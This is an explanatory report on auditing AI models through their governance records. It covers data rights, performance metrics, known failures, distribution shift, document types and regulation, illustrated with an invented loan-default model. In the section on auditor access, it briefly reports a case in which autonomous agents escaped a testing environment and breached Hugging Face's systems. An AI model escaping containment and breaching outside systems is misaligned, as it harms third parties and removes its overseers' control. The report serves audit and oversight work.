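# Questions for challenging an AI model through its governance record: data ownership, metrics, failure modes and distribution shift

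## The four questions and what they ask

An AI model's governance record is the set of documents in which an organisation records what data went into the model, how the developers tested it, where it goes wrong, who approved it and who answers for it. Some of these documents follow a set format, such as the model card (a short summary of one model) and the datasheet (the equivalent for one dataset). Others are test reports, approval minutes, incident logs and monitoring reports. An auditor can use the record to challenge the model. In this report, an auditor is anyone independent of the developers who reviews the record, whether they work inside the organisation, for a public audit office or for an outside firm.

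Four questions do most of the work:

1. Who owned the data that this model learned from, and did they permit this use?
2. Which datasets stand behind each performance figure?
3. Which failures do you know about, and how did you find them?
4. How does the model behave when conditions differ from those in its training data?

The answers inform a single decision, whether to accept the model, accept it with conditions, or refuse it. Usually the auditor advises and someone with authority over the model decides.

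If the organisation had no right to train on the data, good test results do not make up for it. The decision-maker must then refuse the model, or accept it on condition that the organisation obtains a licence or retrains without the disputed data. Knowing which datasets produced the performance figures helps the auditor judge how far to trust them. When nobody can name the data behind a figure, the auditor sets the figure aside, and a model with no usable figures is not ready for acceptance. Known failures mostly affect the conditions of acceptance. A lender can accept a model that misjudges self-employed applicants if staff handle those applications by hand, but should refuse one that fails on the cases it exists to catch. The model's behaviour when circumstances change determines where an acceptance applies and how long it lasts before someone has to test the model again.

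Banks already have a version of the middle option. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank generally validates a model before first using it, but may have to use it sooner to meet an urgent business need. In that case, sound practice is to inform the people involved of the model's limitations, and to restrict its use or monitor its performance more closely.

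### Where the questions come from

The four questions recur, in different words and combinations, in research on documenting datasets and models, in bank practice and in public audit. They do not come from any single standard. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed frameworks and 22 empirical studies of their use. The documentation guidance from the nonprofit Partnership on AI includes a chapter, *3.4.2.3 Evaluation*, that reprints sample questions from two groups of researchers. Developers answering them should be able to name the datasets they tested on, disclose any bias or safety risks they know of, and state the "expected performance on unseen data or data with different distributions".

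To manage risk, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators want banks to assess how developers selected their data, identify a model's limitations and errors, and keep checking the model as clients and market conditions change. They also want effective challenge, which is critical analysis by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Their guidance is not binding, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a framework from the US Government Accountability Office, pairs questions for public auditors with procedures for answering them. Its question about data sources concerns provenance, the documented history of the data, and does not mention ownership.

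*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft written for NIST, the US standards agency, comes closest to covering all four questions in one place. Its default templates have fields for a dataset's rights holders, the datasets used in evaluation, limitations such as known failure modes, and performance under distributional shifts. The field for evaluation datasets is "recommended", those for rights holders and limitations are recommended only in certain circumstances, and the one for distributional shifts is optional. A developer could leave all four blank and still claim conformity, so an auditor who wants the answers has to ask for them.

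### Why the auditor starts from the record

A written record commits the developer to claims that someone can check. If it says that version 2 of a model reached 91.2% accuracy on 10,000 loans, an auditor can ask for those loans and repeat the calculation. If the result differs, the developer cannot easily say that the claim meant something else. An auditor could not test a vague claim such as "the model works well" in this way.

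Some facts about a model are also lost unless somebody records them. An engineer can learn a good deal about a finished model's structure by inspecting it, but not who reviewed the legal position of the data or what instructions the labellers received. Winecoff and Bogen warn that such information may be very difficult to reconstruct later, and they recommend recording it during development. A gap in the record is therefore itself a finding, even if the undocumented work was good.

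The other reason is that the record is often all an auditor has. Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026), in *PASTA*, a paper on a tool for checking compliance with AI rules, observe that most regulatory audits of AI systems rely on documentation as their primary evidence. Internal teams may see everything, but outside researchers often see only what a system produces in response to their inputs, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe a continuing conflict in which auditors seek deeper access and companies resist, citing trade secrets and privacy. In one case they describe, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's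 offices. The researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

How much an auditor needs access to a model's internals depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits by training small neural networks as auditors, varying their access to the model's internals, the number of queries they could make and their computing capacity. For estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, queries and computing capacity mattered more than access to the internals. For detecting whether a developer had substituted the response to one input for the response to another, access to the internals was decisive. An auditor without that access can still examine performance in depth, but is poorly equipped to catch deliberate deception.

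An auditor who has all of a model's training data still does not know how the model behaves because, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the same data can produce many models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. These differences come from developers' later choices, which an auditor would look for in the governance record.

### How developers train, validate and test a model

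This section and later ones use an invented example. A consumer lender wants a model that flags loan applications likely to end in default. It defines default as three missed payments within the first twelve months. The lender has 100,000 past loans, issued from 2021 to 2023, and knows how each turned out. For each loan, it has the applicant's income, the amount borrowed and similar details. It has also bought the applicants' earlier repayment histories from a credit bureau, a company that collects these histories and sells them to lenders. The developers divide the loans at random into three sets.

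The training data consists of 70,000 past loans. The model's parameters are adjustable numbers that determine how much each detail about an applicant counts towards the prediction. A training program repeatedly predicts the outcomes of these loans, compares the predictions with what happened, and adjusts the parameters to shrink the error. A flexible enough model can memorise peculiarities of those borrowers that hold for nobody else, a fault known as overfitting.

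The developers use another 20,000 loans as validation data to make choices that training does not settle: how complex the model should be, how long to train it, and how high the predicted risk must be before the model raises a flag. They build several candidates, compare them on the validation data and keep the best. Because they chose that candidate for its score on these loans, the score is likely to overstate how well it will perform on new ones.

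The last 10,000 loans are the test set. The developers should use them only once, to measure performance after every choice is final. The EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, makes the same distinctions. Under the Act, training data are used to fit the learnable parameters, validation data to tune the rest, and testing data to provide "an independent evaluation". Validation data may be part of the training set. GAO warns that when training and test data overlap, the results can be inflated and the model may perform worse on unfamiliar data.

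Developers use "validation" to mean tuning a model on the validation data, while banks use it to mean an examination by a specialist, called a validator, of whether the finished model performs as expected and where its limits lie. The sentence "we validated the model on 20,000 loans" in a lender's record may therefore describe only tuning. An auditor should find out which sense the writer meant before giving any credit for it.

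### What a performance metric measures

A performance metric is a number that summarises how a model's predictions compare with what actually happened. For a model that gives yes-or-no answers, the common metrics all come from four counts. Suppose the lender's test produced these:

| | Borrower defaulted | Borrower repaid | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model flagged the loan | 560 | 640 | 1,200 |
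| Model did not flag it | 240 | 8,560 | 8,800 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

- Accuracy is the share of all predictions that were right: (560 + 8,560) / 10,000 = 91.2%.
- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of actual defaults that the model caught: 560 / 800 = 70%.
- Specificity is the share of good loans that the model correctly left alone: 8,560 / 9,200 = 93%.
- Precision is the share of flagged loans that really did default: 560 / 1,200 = 46.7%.

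The same test produces 91.2% or 46.7%, depending on which metric the developer chose to report. Accuracy is the most familiar of the four metrics and here the least informative. Google's teaching material on these metrics gives the extreme case of a model that always answers "no" when only 1% of cases are positive. That model is 99% accurate and useless. The lender's case is similar. A rule that flagged nobody would be right about the 9,200 borrowers who repaid, giving it an accuracy of 92%, higher than the model's.

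The metrics also depend on choices made outside the model. Lowering the risk level at which the model flags a borrower catches more defaults but generally flags more good borrowers too, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Precision depends on how common default is among the loans in the test. If only 4% of borrowers defaulted instead of 8%, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, precision would drop from 46.7% to about 30%. A figure quoted without its dataset is therefore hard to interpret, even if it was calculated correctly.

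### The lender's record

This is an extract from what the lender keeps on file:

> *Model:* Consumer loan default flag, version 2, approved March 2025. The head of credit risk is the accountable owner. *Training data:* We trained the model on our own loans from 2021 to 2023 and repayment histories bought from a credit bureau. We hold a valid licence for all purchased data. *Performance:* The model reached 91.2% accuracy on a held-out test set of 10,000 loans. *Known limitations:* We found no critical failures in testing. Accuracy is slightly lower for applicants with short credit histories. *Robustness:* Performance remained stable throughout testing. We monitor the model monthly and will retrain it if conditions change.

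A busy committee could approve this in five minutes. Every statement in it may be true, and none is yet evidence.

The licence shows that the lender may use the bureau's data for some purpose, but an auditor would want to see the contract, because permission to look up an applicant's history does not necessarily include permission to train a model on it. The bureau also collected those histories from other lenders, who may have attached their own terms.

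The accuracy figure is weak evidence of the model's quality, since flagging nobody would score higher. The developers describe the test loans as "held-out", but confirming this would require the list of loans and a record of who used them and when.

"No critical failures" depends on what the developers counted as critical and how hard they looked. The admission about short credit histories could hide a complete failure to detect defaults in that group. Suppose 1,000 of the test loans went to such applicants and 80 of them defaulted. A model that missed all 80 defaults and wrongly flagged 20 good borrowers would still be 90% accurate in that group, which is only slightly lower than 91.2%.

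The developers drew the test loans at random from the same three years as the training loans, so the test could not show how stable the model would be in a later recession or with customers the lender had never served. The lender promised to retrain the model "if conditions change" but specified no measurement or threshold, so nobody reading the monthly monitoring reports could tell when it had broken that promise.

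## The documents that make up the record, and how complete they are

The lender's extract is a summary, and each claim in it should rest on a longer document written at a particular stage of the model's life. Nine kinds of document cover most of what an auditor needs, although organisations combine and rename them freely, and a small firm may keep four of them in one spreadsheet.

| Document | Who usually writes it | When | What it can answer |
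|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | The team that gathered or bought the dataset | On creating the dataset, and when its contents change | Who owned the data and what they permitted; which people and periods the data cover |
| Model card | The model's developers | On releasing each version | Which datasets stand behind the performance figures; known failures, in brief |
| Supplier's factsheet | The company selling the model or service | Before the sale, with later updates | Something on all four questions, in the supplier's words |
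| System card | The developer of the whole product | At launch | Known failures of the product, including its safeguards |
| Model inventory | A central risk team, using entries from each model's owner | Continuously | None of the four directly; which models exist and who answers for them |
| Validation report | A validator | Before first use, then at intervals or after a major change | Whether the performance figures hold up; failures; behaviour under changed conditions |
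| Change log | Developers and engineers | At every change | Whether the performance figures still describe the model in use |
| Incident log | Staff who run or use the model | When something goes wrong | Failures that testing missed |
| Monitoring report | The team running the model | On a schedule, such as monthly | Behaviour under changed conditions; new failures |

### Documents about data, models and products

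Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet in *Datasheets for Datasets*, which first circulated in 2018. They took the idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet describing how it performs and what it is suitable for. Their questions cover why a dataset was created, how it was collected, cleaned and labelled, and how it is distributed and maintained. They also cover consent and any restrictions third parties have placed on the data, so the datasheet is the natural place to look for rights holders, the people or bodies with legal rights over the data. The lender should have one datasheet for its own loans and another for the credit bureau's histories, and the bureau datasheet should set out the terms of the contract.

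*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, 2019) introduced the model card, in which developers state what a model is for and report its performance separately for different groups and conditions, instead of as one average. The format has separate sections for training data and evaluation data, so an auditor looking for the datasets behind a figure can start there. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared five documentation formats and described model cards as static in practice. A card written for version 1 may still be the only one available when users have moved on to version 3.

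Matthew Arnold and colleagues at IBM proposed the factsheet for customers of AI services in *FactSheets* (2019). They modelled it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer takes responsibility for its product meeting a standard. A factsheet covers the whole service that the customer buys, which may combine several models. It can touch on all four questions, but the supplier chooses the wording and wants to sell the service, so an auditor should treat its contents as claims to test.

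System cards also cover more than a single model. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, which rests on the argument that risk arises throughout the chain from data to model to product. A system card typically covers the product's intended use, its model and data, its test results and its known limitations. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long ones for their main models. Meta has published 22 shorter ones for general readers, explaining systems such as the ranking of posts on Facebook and Instagram.

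A document's name is a poor guide to its contents. Microsoft's Transparency Notes serve much the same purpose as system cards, according to Sidhpurwala and colleagues, while Google mainly publishes model cards and separate safety documents. An auditor who asks a supplier for "the model card" may get anything from two paragraphs to two hundred pages, so it is better to ask for specific facts.

### Documents that build up in use

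A model inventory should list every model an organisation uses, with its owner, purpose, version and approval date. An auditor can compare it with purchase records and with the models each department runs. Any model missing from the inventory probably has no other documents.

The validation report should contain tests that the developers did not run, the validator's objections, and the developers' responses to those objections. If it only repeats the developers' results, it adds little. An incident log depends on people reporting what they see, so an empty log may mean that the model works well or that staff did not know the log existed.

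These documents are most useful when read together. The lender's model flagged 12% of the test loans. If the monitoring report for June 2025 shows it flagging 20% of new applications, either riskier people are applying or someone has lowered the level of predicted risk at which the model raises a flag. The reader should be able to tell which from the change log. If a developer lowered that level in April, the 91.2% accuracy still listed in the model card was measured at a setting the lender no longer uses.

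The same June report could not show how accurate the model was on June's applications. Default can occur at any point in a loan's first twelve months, so the lender will not have the full outcomes until the middle of 2026. Before then it can track incoming applications, the model's flags and the earliest defaults. A claim such as "performance remained stable" in a report from the first few months is therefore supported by very little evidence.

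### Who has to keep these records

Most of these documents began as voluntary proposals or as good practice inside firms. The broadest legal duty to keep them is in the EU's AI Act. Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, and an auditor will recognise most of them:

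- a description of the training data, including its provenance and how the provider obtained and selected it (the Annex even uses the word "datasheets");
- the validation and testing data, the metrics, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed;
- the system's limitations, including its accuracy for particular groups of people, and the unintended outcomes that the provider can foresee;
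- changes to the system over its life, and a plan for monitoring it after sale.

The list is weaker on data ownership and distribution shift. It covers where data came from but does not directly require the provider to say who held rights over it. It requires measures of robustness without specifying a test on data that differ from the training data. The provider must show the file to regulators on request but need not publish it. *Article 11, EU AI Act* provides for a single combined set of documents where other EU product law already requires documentation, as it does for machinery or toys. The Commission can amend Annex IV as technology develops.

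None of this binds providers of high-risk systems yet. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed it. According to the law firm Garrigues's *AI digital omnibus regulation has been published*, systems in the sensitive fields listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education and employment, now have until 2 December 2027. Those built into products that EU safety law already covers have until 2 August 2028. The amendment also simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized companies and for "small mid-caps", the next size up, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

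If the lender operated in the EU, the December 2027 date would apply to its model, because Annex III includes assessing people's creditworthiness. But the Act's transitional rules exempt a system already in use by then until its design changes significantly, so an auditor could spend years reviewing a model that Article 11 doesn't require anyone to document. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have had separate duties to document their models and publish a summary of their training data.

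#### The US rule on health software

The US government is abolishing one of the most detailed documentation duties, which applies to electronic health record software, used by hospitals to keep patients' notes. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, certifies this software. Since January 2025, certified software offering a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, has had to give users 31 "source attributes" for it. Both officials and critics call the result a model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of the attributes, including the tool's funding source, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of its training and test data. Other attributes cover known risks, validation and plans for monitoring.

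In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping the requirement, and it did so in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule published on 28 October 2026. The removal takes effect on 28 December, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the rule. The rule removes developers' duty to display the attributes. Pennic (2026) explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that they also no longer have to keep the attributes up to date, or to manage the risks of their predictive tools as a condition of certification.

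ONC gave four reasons in its proposal, which the California Department of Justice (2026) set out to oppose them. ONC said that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information, and that the expected benefits had not appeared. It also said that oversight was inconsistent because other technology companies working in healthcare faced no such duty, and that a lighter burden would encourage innovation. ONC added that it knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened a source attribute. In the final rule, as Nonalgorithmic reports, it also argued that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and federal rules against discrimination should address the safety of algorithms.

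A large majority of the public comments on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some commenters said the people who actually read model cards were the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee the software. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Comments on ASTP/ONC Health Care Technology Interoperability Proposed Rule* (2026) likewise reported that hospitals found the attributes useful when buying and introducing tools. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* said the university had found them helpful in screening and evaluating models.

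Some of the other evidence against the rule is indirect. California relied partly on its own inquiry into hospitals, begun in August 2022, more than two years before the attributes became compulsory. Hospitals told the state that they knew little about how suppliers built their models. Their answers show that they needed the information, but not that model cards met that need. California also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a body of health systems and technology firms. About 90% of some 150 respondents rated transparency as important, but people often rate documents as important without ever opening them. Neither side produced a study of whether hospitals with model cards chose better tools or treated patients better.

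The health department estimates the saving at $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year. That figure covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven others, so it is not an estimate of what model cards cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the software's developers, welcomed several of the changes but didn't mention model cards.

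Some opponents suggested improving the requirement and keeping it. California wanted ONC to revise the cards if clinicians found them hard to use. The American College of Physicians' *ACP comments on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) proposed a framework that matches transparency requirements to a tool's risk. It also warned that suppliers might start charging extra for features that certification used to require. From 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to write them into its contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for them again with every update. Large hospital groups may have the bargaining power to do that, but small rural hospitals may not.

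#### Canada's guideline for financial institutions

Canada is adding duties while the United States removes them. In September 2025, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canadian banks and insurers, published its final Guideline E-23 on model risk, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers AI models and traditional statistical models, including those bought from outside suppliers. OSFI expects each institution to keep an inventory of its models and to document them throughout their life cycle, in more depth where the risk is greater. OSFI supervises institutions against the guideline even though it is not a statute, so auditors at Canadian lenders will soon be able to expect an inventory when they ask for one.

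### How complete the published documents are

Researchers have mostly studied public documents because those are the ones they can get. Their surveys therefore show how much an outsider can learn. An organisation's internal files may be more complete.

The largest survey, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It examined about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face. About three-quarters of the cards had the training section filled in. Fewer than one in five had anything under limitations or under evaluation, where an auditor would look for known failures and for the data behind the performance figures. Even fewer had anything under environmental impact.

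Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, returned to Hugging Face with a smaller sample of 100 cards. They checked each for 11 topics and graded the coverage as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. These are the approximate shares of cards that covered each topic at all, where the paper gives a figure:

| Topic | Share of cards covering it |
|---|---:|
| Model architecture, computing requirements, evaluation metrics | over 90% |
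| Safety evaluation | 65% |
| Bias and fairness | 60% |
| Out-of-scope uses | 60% |
| Interpretability (how the model reaches its outputs) | 20% |

Evaluation appears to have gone from one of the least covered topics to one of the most covered, but the two surveys are hard to compare. A hundred cards is a small sample, and developers of better-known models tend to write more complete cards. A card can also count as covering "evaluation metrics" if it mentions an accuracy figure without naming the test set. Many of the cards that covered safety, bias or limitations did so superficially.

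Even complete cards are hard to compare because their section titles vary so much. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different titles, including 97 for information on how to use a model and 52 for evaluation. An auditor who searches a card for "limitations" and finds nothing therefore cannot conclude that the developers left them out. Mamirov and colleagues recommend a common core of 20 to 30 fields in a format that software can read.

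They also scored 50 models on their public documentation as a whole. For each item in a scoring framework, a program searched the web for evidence and three language models voted on whether the coverage was detailed, superficial or missing. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3 in total. The models lost the most points on deceptive behaviour by the model (148), hallucinations, meaning invented facts (124), and child safety (116). Each of these items was worth four points per model, or 200 in all, so the models lost 74% of the available points on deception. These totals do not show which items were missing most often, because an item worth one point could lose at most 50, however rarely developers covered it.

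Documents can score high in this framework without containing answers to all four of an auditor's questions. The framework has items for training data and for resistance to deliberate attack, but none for who holds rights in the data, which datasets were used to produce general performance figures, or how the model behaves when conditions drift away from those in training.

The choice of items can move a company from near the top of a ranking to the bottom. The *Atlas* put xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, among the best at about 80%. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers from Stanford and other universities score large developers on 100 indicators, gave it 14, the joint lowest score. The *Atlas* gives 45% of its marks to safety tests and severe risks. The Index puts much more weight on where training data came from, how much computing power the developer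 used, and what happens after release.

The Index's average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers had made the indicators tougher and added new companies, which may explain part of the fall. They found developers most secretive about training data, computing power and the effects of their models in use. An auditor is therefore unlikely to learn who owned the data from a large developer's public documents, even long ones.

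Regulatory approval does not guarantee a fuller public record. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Mehta and colleagues read the public summaries of 1,012 AI medical devices that the FDA had reviewed, and scored each on 17 characteristics, including its data and its performance. The average score was 3.3. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no performance metric. The FDA may well have seen more in the manufacturers' confidential submissions than a hospital sees in the summary when deciding whether to buy a device.

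### Why developers leave things out, and the replies

Developers often object that full documentation would give away trade secrets, and Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that details of training methods, data sources and design can help competitors. The objection is reasonable when a developer has spent millions finding out which mixture of data works best, but much less so for most of what an auditor wants to know. For example, a rival lender gains little from learning that the test set consisted of 10,000 loans issued between 2021 and 2023, or that the model does badly on short credit histories.

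Much of the dispute is also about publication, but an auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement and read the file in private. Competition alone doesn't justify refusing that kind of access. Developers may also fear that a list of data sources would help rights holders sue them, which is understandable but doesn't make the list a trade secret. IBM's score of 95 in the 2025 Transparency Index shows that a commercial developer can disclose nearly everything the Index covers. However, IBM sells mainly to businesses that want such assurances, so disclosure may harm it less than it would harm a company competing to build the most capable model.

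Secrecy is also a problem for customers. In California's inquiry, hospitals described important information as hidden behind "proprietary walls", and said they relied on suppliers' own assessments that the tools were ethical and unbiased. A hospital in that position has bought a model without being able to get answers about its data ownership, metrics, failure modes or distribution shift.

Security is a stronger reason to withhold some details than others. If the lender published the exact level of risk at which its model raises a flag, some applicants would adjust their answers to stay below it. If an AI company published the prompts that defeat its safeguards, anyone could use them. In both cases the developer can disclose the type of failure and how often it occurs while keeping the method confidential. Software companies already handle vulnerabilities similarly, by fixing a flaw and then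 publishing it under a standard identifier. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose identifiers of this kind for AI safety hazards. This approach works less well for a flaw that nobody knows how to fix, because the flaw might never be published, and users still need to know about it, at least in general terms.

The effort required probably explains more blank fields than any other reason. Good documentation takes work from engineers, safety staff and lawyers, who often sit in different teams and keep separate files. Volunteers who share models on Hugging Face have no such teams, which *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives as a reason why so many cards are incomplete. One counterargument is that the effort can be worthwhile. When Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, downloads rose moderately.

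A newer approach is to have AI write the documents. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 2,541 models and datasets, giving language models a research paper and asking them to fill in a card from it. They found a trade-off between completeness, the share of expected fields filled in, and faithfulness to the source. To build their reference cards, they had another language model correct drafts against the paper, the code and the Hugging Face page. On a sample of 100 cards, these corrections raised one human reviewer's average rating from 3.7 to 4.5 out of five and another's from 3.0 to 3.7.

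Until now, auditors have been able to treat a blank field as a sign that something is missing. Language models make such gaps harder to spot, because they can easily fill the field with a plausible sentence about data that nobody checked. For any passage a model drafted, the auditor should ask which document it came from and who in the organisation confirmed it.

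## How a question becomes an audit test

An auditor who asks where a figure came from will usually get an answer. To turn the question into an audit test, the auditor also has to decide beforehand what would count as a satisfactory answer, look for evidence that could prove the answer wrong, and write up the result so that someone has to act on it.

### From question to finding

In its record, the lender claims 91.2% accuracy on 10,000 test loans. Before examining the claim, the auditor needs a criterion, which is the standard the lender ought to meet. Without one, the auditor has only an opinion, which the developers can dispute with their own. The criterion can come from a law, a contract or the lender's own policy. For example, the policy might require developers to update the model card within 30 days of any change that affects performance.

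The auditor then requests documents by name, such as the saved copy of version 2, the list of test loans with their outcomes, the model's prediction for each loan, and the change log since approval. A broad request like "everything you have on testing" tends to produce many files but not the important one. Files exported directly from the lender's systems are better evidence than a summary written for the audit, because the writer may make events look more orderly than they were.

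The auditor checks the documents against each other before interviewing anyone. Here the predictions match the outcomes for 9,120 of the 10,000 loans, so the 91.2% was calculated correctly. But according to the change log, a developer lowered the predicted risk at which the model flags a loan in April 2025, a month after approval, and the model card is still dated March.

The auditor then asks the developer about the mismatch between the log and the card. The developer explains that managers wanted to catch more defaults, and that engineers keep the log while the credit risk team keeps the card. The auditor separately asks the same question of the head of credit risk, who had not heard of the change. Interviews are weak evidence on their own, because people often describe a procedure as it is supposed to work, but they are useful for finding out why two documents differ.

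The next step is re-performance, the auditor's own repetition of a calculation or test. The auditor runs version 2 on the same 10,000 loans at the current setting. It flags 2,000 of them, catching 640 of the 800 defaults and wrongly flagging 1,360 good borrowers. Accuracy is now (640 + 7,840) / 10,000, or 84.8%. The written finding might read:

> *Criterion:* Policy requires developers to update the model card within 30 days of any change that affects performance. *Condition:* The card lists 91.2% accuracy, but accuracy on the same loans is 84.8% at the setting in use since April 2025. *Cause:* Engineers record changes in a log that the people who write the card do not receive. *Effect:* The credit committee believes that the model wrongly flags 7% of good borrowers, when the actual rate is about 15%.

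The change may have been sensible, since the model now catches 80% of defaults instead of 70%. But the lender is no longer using the balance between missed defaults and false alarms that the committee approved.

A recommendation should deal with the cause. Correcting the card would fix one number, but sending the log to the card's authors should also prevent the next error. To follow up, the auditor returns some months later and checks whether the card reflects a more recent change. An auditor who only confirmed that the card now shows 84.8% could miss a repeat of the same failure.

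### Grading the answers

Some answers to the four questions are much better supported than others, so it helps to grade them. The scale below is a working convention that no regulator prescribes, and auditors can adapt it.

| Grade | What the auditor has | Example from the lender |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No answer | Nobody knows who chose the test loans |
| 1 | A bare assertion | "We hold a valid licence for all purchased data" |
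| 2 | A document from the team making the claim | The developers' test report |
| 3 | Agreement with evidence that the team does not control | The credit bureau confirms the contract and its terms |
| 4 | A result the auditor has reproduced | The auditor runs the model and gets 91.2% |

Grade 0 is common even for official auditors. For EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), twelve national audit offices worked through more than 92 questions about their governments' readiness for AI, and some could not get responses to all of them.

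The grade applies to the evidence for an answer, not to the model. The lender's accuracy figure can reach grade 4 and still be lower than the 92% the lender would get by flagging nobody. A single sentence may also need several grades. For "91.2% accuracy on a held-out test set", the auditor may have reproduced the number but have only the developers' word that the loans were held out. Averaging the two grades would hide the weaker evidence, so the whole claim should get the lower grade.

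Some answers cannot reach grade 4. No calculation can establish who owned the training data, so a contract that the other party has confirmed is about the best evidence an auditor can get. For claims about performance, an auditor should be reluctant to accept less than grade 4 when the model affects people's income, liberty or health.

### How GAO pairs questions with procedures

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework* gives public auditors a ready-made version of the middle steps. Under each recommended practice, GAO lists "questions to consider" alongside procedures, which nearly always involve collecting certain documents, reviewing them for specific information, and interviewing certain people. Three of the practices directly concern data and metrics.

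| Practice | One of the questions | Collect | Review | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Sources | How has the organisation documented where the data came from and how it changed them? | Data management plans, provenance records, data inventories and dictionaries | Whether they clearly identify the sources, and whether the data suit the purpose | Data stewards and custodians, data scientists, programme managers |
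| 2.3 Categorization | How did it separate the training, validation and testing data? | Data schemas, which describe how the data are organised | Whether the data are complete, accurate and valid, and which fields are sensitive | The same kinds of people, on how they define the data's attributes |
| 3.2 Metrics | What justifies the chosen metrics? | Performance plans and documents on the metrics | Whether the metrics fit the organisation's goals and constraints | Programme managers and developers |

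A reviewer applying Practice 3.2 would find the lender's main weakness without running the model. The lender wants to identify loans that will default, but accuracy mostly reflects how well a model avoids flagging good loans. The reviewer could write up that finding in an afternoon by comparing the stated purpose with the chosen metric.

Practice 2.3 is less complete. GAO asks how the organisation split its data, but the procedures beside that question deal with schemas and attribute definitions. A schema shows that each loan has a field for income, but usually not which loans went into the test set. An auditor has to ask separately for the list of records in each set, the date of the split and the code that made it. Elsewhere in the framework, GAO says organisations should document the split before building the model, so that a third party can judge whether the separation was adequate.

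Re-performance falls under practice 3.3, outside these three practices. Auditors collect the models and code and run test cases through them to check whether the results can be reproduced. Someone who used only the metrics practice could therefore approve a well-chosen metric even if its value was wrong.

### The six-country catalogue

The UK's National Audit Office and the audit offices of Brazil, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway have since produced a catalogue for auditing AI in government. It covers six areas: governance and accountability, data quality and management, model development, evaluation before deployment, change control, and monitoring in live operation. The catalogue turns the AI risks at each stage of a system's life into a checklist of what a public body should be able to show. A companion tool lists the controls auditors should expect and makes evidence easier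 to collect.

The audit offices intend the catalogue for public bodies as well as auditors, so that managers can assemble the evidence while they build a system and avoid surprises later. The separate heading for change control is useful because the lender's finding above arose entirely from a change after approval. Data ownership has no heading of its own, so an auditor using the catalogue should make sure that someone asks about rights in the data as well as data quality.

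Five of the six offices, all but Brazil's, had earlier written a joint white paper with its own audit catalogue. The Bundesrechnungshof, Germany's audit office, describes it on its page *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* as the first internationally agreed paper of its kind. In *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, the Norwegian audit office's article on the paper, Jan Roar Beckstrom argued that auditors do not necessarily need highly specialised knowledge. Much of the work resembles any project audit. A generalist can ask whether the agency had a clear goal and who will maintain the model once the consultants have left. But an auditor needs machine learning skills to test whether a documented model is reproducible, or to train rival models to check whether the developers chose a good one.

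### Effective challenge in banks

A good audit test can still fail to change anything. US bank regulators address this through "effective challenge", critical analysis meant to get a model changed. In their revised guidance of April 2026 (SR 26-2), the Federal Reserve and two other agencies apply it from a model's development through monitoring and ask three things of the people who do it.

Expertise means understanding the model well enough to criticise it. Independence means being free enough of the developers' interests to stay objective. If the lender's validator reports to the head of credit risk, who is also the model's accountable owner, the validator's next pay rise depends on someone who wants the model approved. Standing means having enough influence to get a change made. An auditor can test it by checking what happened to the validator's last ten objections. If the developers overruled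 all ten without giving written reasons, the validator has no standing, regardless of their formal position.

The regulators add that the quality of validation depends more on how rigorous the review is than on how a bank organizes its departments. A separate validation team therefore doesn't prove that a bank has effective challenge, and a bank can have effective challenge without such a team.

#### What changed in 2026

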